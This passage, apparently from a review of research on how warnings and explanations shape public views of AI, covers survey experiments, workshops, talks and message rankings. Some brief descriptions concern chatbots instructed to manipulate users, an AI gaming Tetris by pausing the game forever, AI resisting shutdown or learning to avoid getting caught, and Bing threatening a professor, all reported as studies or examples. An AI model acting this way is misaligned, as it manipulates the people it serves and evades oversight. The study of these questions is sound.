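The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on present harms were positive, whereas they would be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The only one that remains significant after adjustment is from the first experiment, where reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18.

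The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the impact of present harms, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment and did not recur in the third experiment. The article's text gives p-values for these effects but no intervals. Approximate intervals calculated from the third experiment's p-values run from about −0.2 to +0.4 for impact and from about −0.2 to +0.3 for likelihood, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely, although a much smaller one is still possible. The two experiments also differed somewhat, since half the participants in the second were British and each person rated only one statement of each kind.

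In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange, because the end of humanity ought to matter more than biased decisions. Perhaps they were reporting a general unease about AI and had not considered each outcome separately. If so, small shifts in the impact ratings mean less than they appear to.

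Some readers have overstated the result. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the common claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

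Extinction warnings could draw attention away from AI's present harms without changing survey answers. An editor who puts an extinction story on the front page may drop one about a biased welfare system, and readers cannot worry about a system they have never heard of. In the experiments, the questionnaire reminded participants of present harms by asking about them. The rating scales also let participants say they were very worried about everything, whereas a legislature that spends a month on extinction hearings has a month less for other business. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is a poor approximation of months of news coverage.

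*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, reaches a similar conclusion. The result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but it doesn't show how extinction warnings affect funding, regulators' attention or institutions' agendas. To find out, researchers would need to count news stories, hearings and grants over several years and work out which of them the warnings had displaced.

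### From concern to support for policy

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policy and for a petition, but the main text of their article does not report the answers. The other two teams do report effects on policy views, though the warnings they tested concerned less extreme harms.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied 2,142 American adults. Some read that using AI in every Google search would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland does, and that AI's worldwide electricity demand could grow to match that of the Netherlands or Sweden. Others read that AI could greatly reduce buildings' energy use. A control group read neither. Brodeur and colleagues also varied whether the text cited a scientist or a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

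Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100. The control group thought AI would be slightly good for the environment, averaging 8.5, and the warning lowered this by 29 points. Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged about 42 in the control group, and the warning raised it by only 5 points, less than a fifth of the change in views on AI's environmental impact.

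Even the 5 points are uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.027 from a one-sided test, which can detect only a change in the direction they had predicted. This choice is legitimate because they preregistered that direction, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance.

The warning about electricity also affected opinions on matters it did not mention. People who read it became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity, by about 10 points. They also expected to use chatbots less, although they were no less willing to choose an AI-enabled thermostat over an ordinary one. A campaigner for regulation might welcome the wider pessimism, but it is a fault for anyone who wants concern to be proportionate, because a data centre's power use has little to do with most of the other ways AI could affect people.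 The hopeful text did not make people more optimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that this is because it focused on buildings, while the warning was about AI in general.

Both texts also made people feel *less* informed about AI and the environment, by about four to five points compared with the control group. They may have realized from a few facts how much they did not know, much as people became less sure they understood a lock after trying to explain how it worked.

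Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested a warning about jobs. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none:

- The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised policies to protect workers.
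- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote AI and automation.
- The balanced statement described the future as uncertain, gave both the hopes and the fears, and promised both kinds of policy.

In the control group, 64% said that politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, and the balanced statement raised it by 4 points. The pessimistic statement also increased the share of people who mentioned job losses when giving their reasons, by 12.1 points.

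These effects may not carry over to extinction warnings. The pessimistic politician offered a remedy along with the threat, as Witte's model recommends, but the one-sentence statement of 2023 offered none. Participants also had to answer questions about the politician's statement correctly to continue, so they probably read it more closely than voters read most political messages. Battiston and colleagues found that the effects roughly doubled among participants who made fewer than three mistakes on those questions.

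Support for regulation, redistribution and education rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one, so the increase did not depend on alarm. Asking people to think about AI in political terms may have been enough to raise support.

The warning raised concern about lost jobs mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI and work. By contrast, the gloomy climate message in the 63-country study did worse with doubters. The difference may be partly because the political parties had not yet taken firm sides on AI.

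Before anyone read a statement, Battiston and colleagues also asked participants how systems such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers. Only 24% of the control group chose the correct answer, prediction, compared with the third expected from guessing. The effects of the statements did not differ significantly between people who knew little about AI and people who knew more. Of the findings in the three studies, this is the most direct evidence on whether understanding AI changes how people respond to warnings. It doesn't rule out that a lesson on AI beforehand would have changed the effects, because people who already know how chatbots work may differ from the rest in many other ways.

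### Petitions, and two months later

Signing a petition takes a little more commitment than answering a survey question. Battiston and colleagues put three petitions on Change.org, one to match each statement, and asked participants whether they would sign one. In the control group, 45% said they would. The pessimistic statement raised this by 0.8 points, with an interval from about −1.7 to +3.3, so it may have had no effect, although it raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points.

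In the paper subtitled *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, the optimistic and balanced statements, not the warnings, lowered willingness to sign a petition, by 3 and 3.5 points respectively. The subtitle could therefore mislead a hasty reader into thinking that warnings discourage people from acting. Nearly all of the drop after the balanced statement was in signatures for the optimistic petition, so it is poor evidence that giving people a balanced account of AI makes the worried ones passive.

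Even stated willingness is a poor guide to action. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did so when they received a link at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues could not match the signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not tell whether the warning raised or lowered the number of signatures.

Some harms may move people to act more than others. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered randomised trial of March 2026 by the research group Social Change Lab. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100 and came last, as it had in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. But a ranking of harms cannot show whether reading about extinction made people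 less willing to act than reading nothing. The study proposed in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* would compare harms in a similar way but also measure actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

Of the three teams, only Battiston and colleagues report a follow-up survey, which reached 2,991 of their participants about two months after the first. The groups no longer differed in how many people wanted politicians to intervene (p = 0.80) or in their support for any specific policy.

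The smaller sample makes this result less conclusive. If people from each group returned at the same rate, the margin of error on the difference between the pessimistic group and the control group was about 5 points. The researchers would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if it had lasted in full, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size. In the meantime, Donald Trump also won the American election and the German government fell, which gave participants other politics to think about. Still, there is no sign that reading one warning changed anyone's policy views for long. A campaign would repeat its message many times, and none of the three teams tested repetition.

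They also did not test a warning that came with an explanation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closer. It had AI experts read material on AI safety, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The experts liked Russell's excerpt best, and their concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Experts are hard to sway because many will have already heard the arguments and made up their minds. Voters who have never heard why control of AI might fail could respond more strongly, as people did when they first read how greenhouse gases warm the planet.

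## Experiments on explaining how AI works and fails

People who explain AI hope to reduce false beliefs about it, encourage more sensible use, or both. Researchers have tested whether explanations have these effects, on groups ranging from 19 university students to several thousand American adults. Results on belief are a poor guide to how people use AI, because a person can know that a chatbot predicts words and still copy a false answer from it.

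### What people believe after an explanation

The FrameWorks Institute ran the largest tests of belief to develop its advice on how to talk about AI. Its researchers tested the four explanations they now recommend: AI finds patterns in data, it is not conscious, its data reflect society's prejudices, and people are involved at every stage.

They began with a pilot survey of 250 people. Each person rated nine statements, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", read one of five short definitions of AI, and rated the statements again. Understanding improved on average, and 21% said that their idea of AI had changed. But everyone read a definition, so there was no comparison group to show how much the answers would have changed without one. One of the nine statements was that AI looks for patterns in data, which they had just read in the definition.

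The main tests were three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The institute dates them to between July 2022 and March 2023, although other dates in its account conflict with this. Participants spent at least 30 seconds on a short message, or read nothing, and then rated how far they agreed with various statements. In its methods supplement, the FrameWorks Institute reports these effects in support of its advice:

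| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | AI is unbiased | Down about 3% with each |
| | Biased AI causes harm | Up 3% to 7% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | Down 4% and 6% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased AI that generates text or images causes harm | Up 2% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased AI that generates text or images causes harm | Up 6.5% |
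| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | Down 4% |
| | Biased AI causes harm | Up nearly 4% |

These changes are small, and several were not statistically significant. If the comparison group averaged 50 on the institute's 100-point scale, a fall of 6% would be 3 points. Some of the significant effects may also be due to chance, because the three surveys tested 32 messages, each against five sets of questions, and the researchers describe no adjustment for the number of tests. About eight of those 160 comparisons would come out significant by chance alone.

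Several of the messages also do more than explain. The one about data describes the harm that biased results do to Black, Brown and low-income communities and ends with a demand for stricter rules, so it both explains AI and warns of present harms. When people who have just read it agree that biased AI causes harm, some may only be repeating what they read.

The institute's researchers concede that defining AI as a process for finding patterns did not seem to be enough to make people see that it can be biased. They also admit that defining AI as lacking awareness may make it seem objective. They already have data on this, since the first survey gave some participants that definition and then asked whether AI is unbiased. But the supplement reports no effects for either definition in the surveys, and none on policy support, although the researchers measured it. The published results therefore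 don't show whether these explanations made people more supportive of regulation.

The evidence that explanations calm fears of an AI takeover is thinner. It comes from six online discussion groups, with 36 people in total, and from short interviews in which researchers asked people about AI, showed them a message and asked again. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The researchers describe them as "seemingly reassured" by the statement that AI is not conscious. (Whether they should have been is another matter, since an AI system could have dangerous aims without being conscious.)

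Concrete cases also moved the group discussions away from existential threats. One case was about AI that some social workers use, which treats records of public benefits as a sign that a child may end up in foster care. Parents with disabilities often depend on these benefits, so the system can mark their families as risky because they received help. After such examples, participants talked about preventing harm and agreed that AI might be useful in some of these settings. But the study had no comparison group that talked for as long without seeing a message, and the survey had no questions about an AI takeover.

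The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) gives campaigners practical guidance drawn from this research. They have fair evidence that a short explanation can slightly reduce some false beliefs, at least for a few minutes. The institute did not test whether reading an explanation made people better at using AI.

### Plainer words, and ten answers at once

Melanie Mitchell's complaint about words such as "thinking" suggests that just describing AI in less human terms might help. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 954 people. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote *The AI Con*, was one of the researchers.

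The team invented eight pairs of products, such as two tutoring apps or two self-driving vehicles, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. The human-like version used words that suggest thinking, intention, a brain or conversation, such as "know", "choose", "neurons" and "tell". The plain version avoided such words. Participants saw one product from each pair described in human-like words and the other in plain words. They then answered one or both of these questions: which product they would trust more, and which they thought would give users better results.

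Overall, describing a product in human-like terms did not make people more likely to trust it. There was a partial exception in the first of the two studies: when the human-like words were about thinking, people chose that version for their own use about 57% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if wording made no difference. The kind of product seemed to matter more, and people who gave reasons mentioned how much was at stake or said they preferred a human to do the job.

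Participants always chose between two imaginary products, so the study cannot show whether either description made people trust AI too much. The result is a reason to doubt that careful vocabulary has much effect by itself, but it is not evidence against explaining AI, because the plain descriptions didn't explain how a product worked or where it might fail.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, let people see one way language models differ from human experts. A model picks each word partly by chance from the likely candidates, so it can answer the same question differently every time. A chatbot usually displays only one answer, which can make it look more certain than it is. Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people, nearly all of them graduate students, a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and also ten answers to the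 same question side by side.

Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on trust or on how human the model seemed, but with so few participants the researchers could have missed even a fairly large effect. In the interviews, trust rose for some participants and fell for others. One saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle and concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, whose question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that if the main answer was the same every time, there would be no need to check it on Google. A third thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew.

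The logic puzzle shows why agreement can mislead. It asks which of three women has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Keira also has a brother, but she is the oldest in hers. Yet eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce begin by naming Keira. A person who went with the majority would have been wrong, much as the search engine was wrong about the football player whose lie was on so many pages. People who see several answers at once also need to know that a model can repeat the same mistake.

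### Less trust or better judgement

For daily use, the goal is calibrated trust. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) argue in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that people need a reasonably accurate idea of how a system works before they can judge when to rely on it. They base this on theory and earlier research, and propose that schools make calibrated trust an explicit aim of lessons about AI.

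Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. She accepts 72 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones, or nine in ten of each, so she isn't telling them apart. Then she reads an alarming article about AI and becomes suspicious of all the chatbot's answers. She now accepts 48 right answers and 12 wrong ones, or six in ten of each. If she had instead taken a good lesson on spotting doubtful answers, she might still accept 72 right answers but only 6 wrong ones.

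| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Share of accepted answers that are right | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 72 | 18 | 80% | 74 |
| General suspicion | 48 | 12 | 80% | 56 |
| Better judgement | 72 | 6 | 92% | 86 |

A correct decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. A researcher who counted only the wrong answers people accepted would judge both the article and the lesson successful. But suspicion makes a person reject 24 more right answers to avoid 6 wrong ones, and the answers the person does accept are no more reliable than before. This tradeoff is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for someone about to send her savings to a stranger, but probably not for someone looking for a recipe.

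Too little trust causes mistakes in practice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyses conversations students had with ChatGPT while answering quiz questions. In 46 of 315 attempts (14.6%), students ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong. In only about 4% of attempts, they followed incorrect advice and got the answer wrong. Part of the gap may be because students received correct advice more often, and so had more chances to ignore it.

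*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research in which chatbots' explanations of their own answers made people trust both right and wrong suggestions more. In the example above, that could mean people accepting 76 right suggestions and 19 wrong ones, instead of 72 and 18. Sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also cites several studies in which explanations of an AI's decisions did not, by themselves, stop people from relying on it too much. The paper reports that describing an AI as having values made people rely on it less when writing, but relying less can be a sign of either suspicion or judgement.

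These findings are about text that makes a particular answer look well reasoned. Teaching people why chatbots make mistakes is a different task, and its effects need to be studied separately.

Researchers have to see what people do with both good and bad output to find out whether a lesson or a message improves judgement. The FrameWorks Institute, Inie and colleagues, and Swoopes and colleagues measured beliefs or feelings of trust, so their results cannot show whether judgement improved. Three experiments from 2026 come closer because participants used a chatbot.

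### A short notice about persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic before and after a conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change those views. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with xAI's Grok 4.5.

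Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice. It said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that they can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, perhaps by presenting information selectively and emphasising one side.

The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 60%. The effect was similar across topics. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had read the notice moved only about 2 points less than those who had not. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

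General trust in generative AI fell by an estimated 0.8 points out of 100, which was not significant. The interval runs from a drop of 2.4 points to a rise of 0.7, so a large loss of trust is unlikely, but a loss about as big as the notice's effect on people's political views is still possible.

Orchinik and Rand interpret the result about trust as a sign that the notice protected people against persuasion in particular. That is reasonable, but the experiments show only that people were harder to persuade. Every participant talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind, so nobody knows whether the notice would also have made them dismiss a balanced account. Most of the questions had decent arguments on both sides, and a person who kept her original opinion was not necessarily right to do so. Orchinik and Rand want further research on how to make people more discerning and on whether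 such notices weaken persuasion for good purposes. For example, other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a notice could make that harder. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

Both sides of the argument about how to talk about AI could claim this result. Orchinik and Rand call their notice an AI literacy intervention in the title and a warning in the text. It explains that people can instruct a model to argue for one side and also warns readers that a model may manipulate them, so nobody can credit the effect to either strategy alone. To separate the two, researchers would have to give some people only the warning and others only a neutral account of how instructions shape a model's answers.

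The notice also has an advantage over a warning about extinction, because it concerns a threat in the next few minutes and the reader can protect herself at once by giving the chatbot's arguments less weight. Kim Witte's model predicts that people will act under these conditions.

### Fifteen minutes as a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a much fuller explanation. They built a game called LLMimic, in which players act as a large language model (LLM) in training. Players first choose the word most likely to come next, then learn to answer questions by imitating examples. Finally, they pick which of two acceptable answers a scoring program rates higher. After each choice they see their score change and read a short lesson, for instance on why models make things up.

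In the experiment, 141 people played the game, which took about 15 minutes, and 133 watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third recommended hotels and gave some of them priority as "Featured". Participants knew that they would not lose real money.

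People who played the game rated their own AI literacy higher than those who watched the video, at 55.2 compared with 51.4 on a scale from 10 to 70. Trust in AI fell from 5.1 to 4.7 out of 7 among the players and from 4.9 to 4.5 among those who watched the video, and the two falls did not differ significantly. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because both the game and the video discussed AI's limitations. If so, people may not need to learn how training works to become more wary.

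The players were also harder to persuade. Their odds of giving money or choosing a featured hotel were 42% lower than the comparison group's. If half of the comparison group had given in, for example, about 37% of the players would have. The result is only just significant (p = 0.045), and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

Unlike Orchinik and Rand, Fan and colleagues included a request that many people would be happy to accept. Players were less likely to agree to that request too. The researchers concede that the game seems to make players more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. This result looks closer to the worked example's 48 and 12 than to its 72 and 6.

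Fan and colleagues do see some signs of better judgement. Among people who agreed to pay, players offered the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 from non-players, and offered the chatbot that gave no cause $43, compared with $61. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so the groups are small and may differ in other ways. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful and more socially responsible. Fan and colleagues find this encouraging because they count hotel recommendations as ethical persuasion. The higher ratings could equally be a mistake, since the chatbot was promoting particular hotels.

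Something other than knowledge of AI may have protected the players. Fan and colleagues checked whether the rise in literacy accounted for the fall in persuasion, and found no sign that it did. People who rated their literacy higher were no harder to persuade. The game also taught players about persuasion itself, by having them produce persuasive messages about losing weight and showing them how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. These lessons resemble Orchinik and Rand's notice, and they may have protected players more than the lessons on how training works did.

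### A workshop for teenagers

The best evidence on judgement comes from a French middle school. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils, mostly aged 13 to 15. Of these, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models generate text, why their answers can be wrong or incomplete, and why a fluent answer still needs checking. They had also practised judging a chatbot's answers and improving prompts, the questions or instructions a user types into it. The other 40 had no workshop.

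Two days after the workshop, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which the pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
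| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average score (of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted far fewer of the bad prompts and only slightly fewer of the good ones, which looks like better judgement. But general suspicion could also produce this pattern if chance helped a little. To check, Clerc and colleagues calculated d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart:

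d′ = z(share of good prompts accepted) − z(share of bad prompts accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.3. The user in the worked example starts with a d′ of 0, because she accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Her d′ stays at 0 if she only becomes more suspicious of all answers, but rises to about 1.8 if she gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The pupils who attended the workshop had an average d′ of 0.53 and the others 0.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15).

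Other results from the same classes are more encouraging. Pupils from the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their judgements depended more on whether the prompt had been complete. Pupils without the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they rejected a complete prompt than when they accepted one, presumably because their own prompts left out something important. Workshop pupils showed no such gap. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem more than it helped them notice one.

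The study has weaknesses that a randomised experiment would avoid. Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the timetable, and did not measure how good the pupils already were at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but were absent for the test. If they were weaker or less keen than the rest, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

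Pupils' ratings of their own familiarity with AI and their attitudes towards it were almost unrelated to their scores (r = 0.01, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). This is another reason for caution about LLMimic, because Fan and colleagues measured its effect on literacy by asking people to rate themselves.

Clerc and colleagues cite an earlier study with a less hopeful result, Puppart and Aru's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025). A short lesson therefore does not guarantee that people will stop accepting wrong answers.

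Pupils in the French workshop also practised predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it and fixing it when it failed, on tasks unrelated to the later science problems. No class heard the explanation without the practice, so the practice may account for much of the improvement. People who read an article about how chatbots fail, or hear a scientist explain it on the radio, do not get that practice.

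## Before-and-after polls, message rankings and focus groups

Campaigners seldom run a randomised experiment to test whether a talk or a slogan works. It is quicker to poll an audience before and after a speech, ask people which of several messages they find most compelling, or play a script to a focus group. None of the studies of this kind on AI compared people who received a message with similar people who received none. People who want the public to take AI's dangers more seriously ran most of these studies.

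### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He summarised its case in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The audience therefore heard a warning and the reasoning behind it, with some opposition from the moderator.

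Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the roughly 180 attendees in an anonymous poll how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and the researchers calculated averages from the midpoints. Among the 89 people whose two answers could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

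| How much people said they had already heard about the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all about it.)

The averages are high partly because respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on "largely unimpeded by external intervention". When AI researchers answered a similar question without that assumption in a 2023 survey, their average answer was 16.2% and the median was 5%. The averages are also high because people who choose to attend an event about why everyone will die are not typical of the public or of Harvard.

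The lack of a comparison group matters less here than it often would, because little else could have changed people's minds in an hour. The event almost certainly caused the change in their answers, but it is harder to tell whether it changed what they believed. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who had just heard the case for extinction may have felt pressure to report a higher number, and that an anonymous poll reduces this pressure without removing it. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If those who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to answer the second, the measured average rise is too large.

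Before the talk, people who knew little about the subject gave much the same estimates as those who knew a lot. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to weigh the objections, such as the possibility that language models can interpret human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. But only two experts changed their answer, which is hardly enough to show a pattern. A simpler explanation for the experts' steadiness is that they had heard the argument before. People also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, so those who found the talk surprising may have decided that they had known very little.

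People also became surer of their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among people who had heard only a little before. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really changed their beliefs. The result is mixed for a teacher who wants concern in proportion to the risk, because the newcomers had spent only an hour on a question that divides the people who study it, and most of what they heard came from one side's best-known advocate.

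Soares was also measuring the effect of a talk he gave about his own book, and the moderator co-wrote the study. They describe the study's weaknesses frankly, and the figures are probably accurate. But a researcher with no stake in the result would have had more reason to poll the audience again some weeks later. Battiston and colleagues did so in their study and found that the effects of a politician's statement had faded.

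An earlier audience moved slightly the other way after hearing both sides. In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in a public debate in Toronto that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it does not. According to the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion at the start. By the end a few had switched to the opponents' side. The organiser, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% of the audience changed their minds, while the blog Global Nerdy gives the opponents' gain as 4%.

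Nobody can compare the size of the two shifts, because a yes-or-no vote does not register a drop from 70% sure to 55% sure. Each audience had also chosen to attend. Still, the Toronto debate, in which two well-known scientists told listeners not to worry, is a reason to doubt that spending an evening on the subject always makes people more worried.

### Four short readings

Soares had a whole evening, whereas Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested the effect of a few minutes of reading. He recruited 20 friends and relatives and 80 paid participants from the research website Prolific, all in the United States, and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts on catastrophic risk. With 25 readers per text, his study allows a small randomised comparison between the texts, but no comparison with people who read nothing.

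The first text is close to a plain warning. It lists experts who are worried and says little about how AI would escape human control. The other three are explained warnings:

- One describes how AI systems pursue their goals literally. A program that engineers trained to avoid losing at Tetris learned to pause the game for ever just before it lost. The text then argues that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.
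- One asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth a trillion dollars and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot tell an honest applicant from a flatterer or a schemer, much as people may be unable to judge a system cleverer than they are.
- One tells a story in which companies keep training away bad behaviour until their systems learn to avoid getting caught, while competition stops anyone from slowing down.

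After reading, people said how the text had affected their concern and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored their answers from −1 (less) to 3 (much more), with 0 meaning no change.

| Text | Average time on the survey | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 |
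| The child with a company | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79% said they had become more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. Wilson concludes that it is "highly tractable" to influence how people see the risk. But he did not measure participants' concern before they read the text, only asked them afterwards whether it had changed. Three of the five answers were degrees of "more" and only one was "less". A participant who wanted to be helpful could easily guess which way to answer, and Wilson knew a fifth of the participants.

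Wilson also relies on a statistic that cannot support his conclusion. Cohen's *f* compares the differences between the groups' averages with the variation in answers within each group. He found an *f* of 0.228 for concern and took it to mean that the readings had a moderate effect. But if all four texts had raised average concern to the same high level, *f* would have been zero. The differences between the groups were also not significant (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation).

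With that caution, the story of gradual loss of control did best on both questions. It begins with things chatbots have already done, such as Microsoft's Bing threatening a philosophy professor, and moves by small steps to AI systems running companies and countries. It was also the longest text, so the extra reading time may have helped as much as the plot.

The plain list of worried experts came second in raising concern, although people spent about half as long on it as on the two explanations it beat. Arguing with friends and family had convinced Wilson that people doubt the risks because they don't understand them. This is the deficit model again, now applied by someone giving the warning. His results offer it little support, since the text that says most about why a system might resist its makers raised the least concern. But the study is also too small to count against explained warnings.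 With four groups of 25, a gap as large as the one he found between the best and worst texts would not be unusual by chance alone.

### Ranking one danger against another

Trippenbach and colleagues tested more messages on more people, using a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling. After they have done this with enough different sets, researchers can rank all the messages. Respondents can't give every message high marks, as they can on an ordinary rating scale.

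The survey of 1,063 people in the United States took place on 20 and 21 October 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, so they saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

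A simple way to score a message is

score = (times people picked it as most compelling − times they picked it as least compelling) ÷ times they saw it

Respondents saw each message about 3,500 times in total. If they picked a message as the most compelling 1,200 times and as the least compelling 500 times, its score would be 0.2. Every question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores average about zero across all the messages. One message's score can rise only if others fall, and some theme has to come last even if people find all six persuasive.

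Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came third, with modest scores. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last overall. In the paper's abstract, existential risk is last "across all demographics", but in the results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

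The result for weapons complicates Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation that people ignore vast, remote dangers. An attack with weapons of mass destruction would also be a catastrophe, and few Americans have experienced one, yet it ranked above inequality and mental health. Perhaps people take a catastrophe more seriously when a human causes it with a weapon they have heard of. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that worries about global security at the time raised the score.

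Three messages are also a small sample of what a speaker could say about a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, because people picked the other two messages as best and worst almost equally often. Different messages about extinction might have changed that theme's place as well, and the researchers acknowledge that they could test only a few possible messages and styles.

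### Why the lowest-ranked message might change more minds

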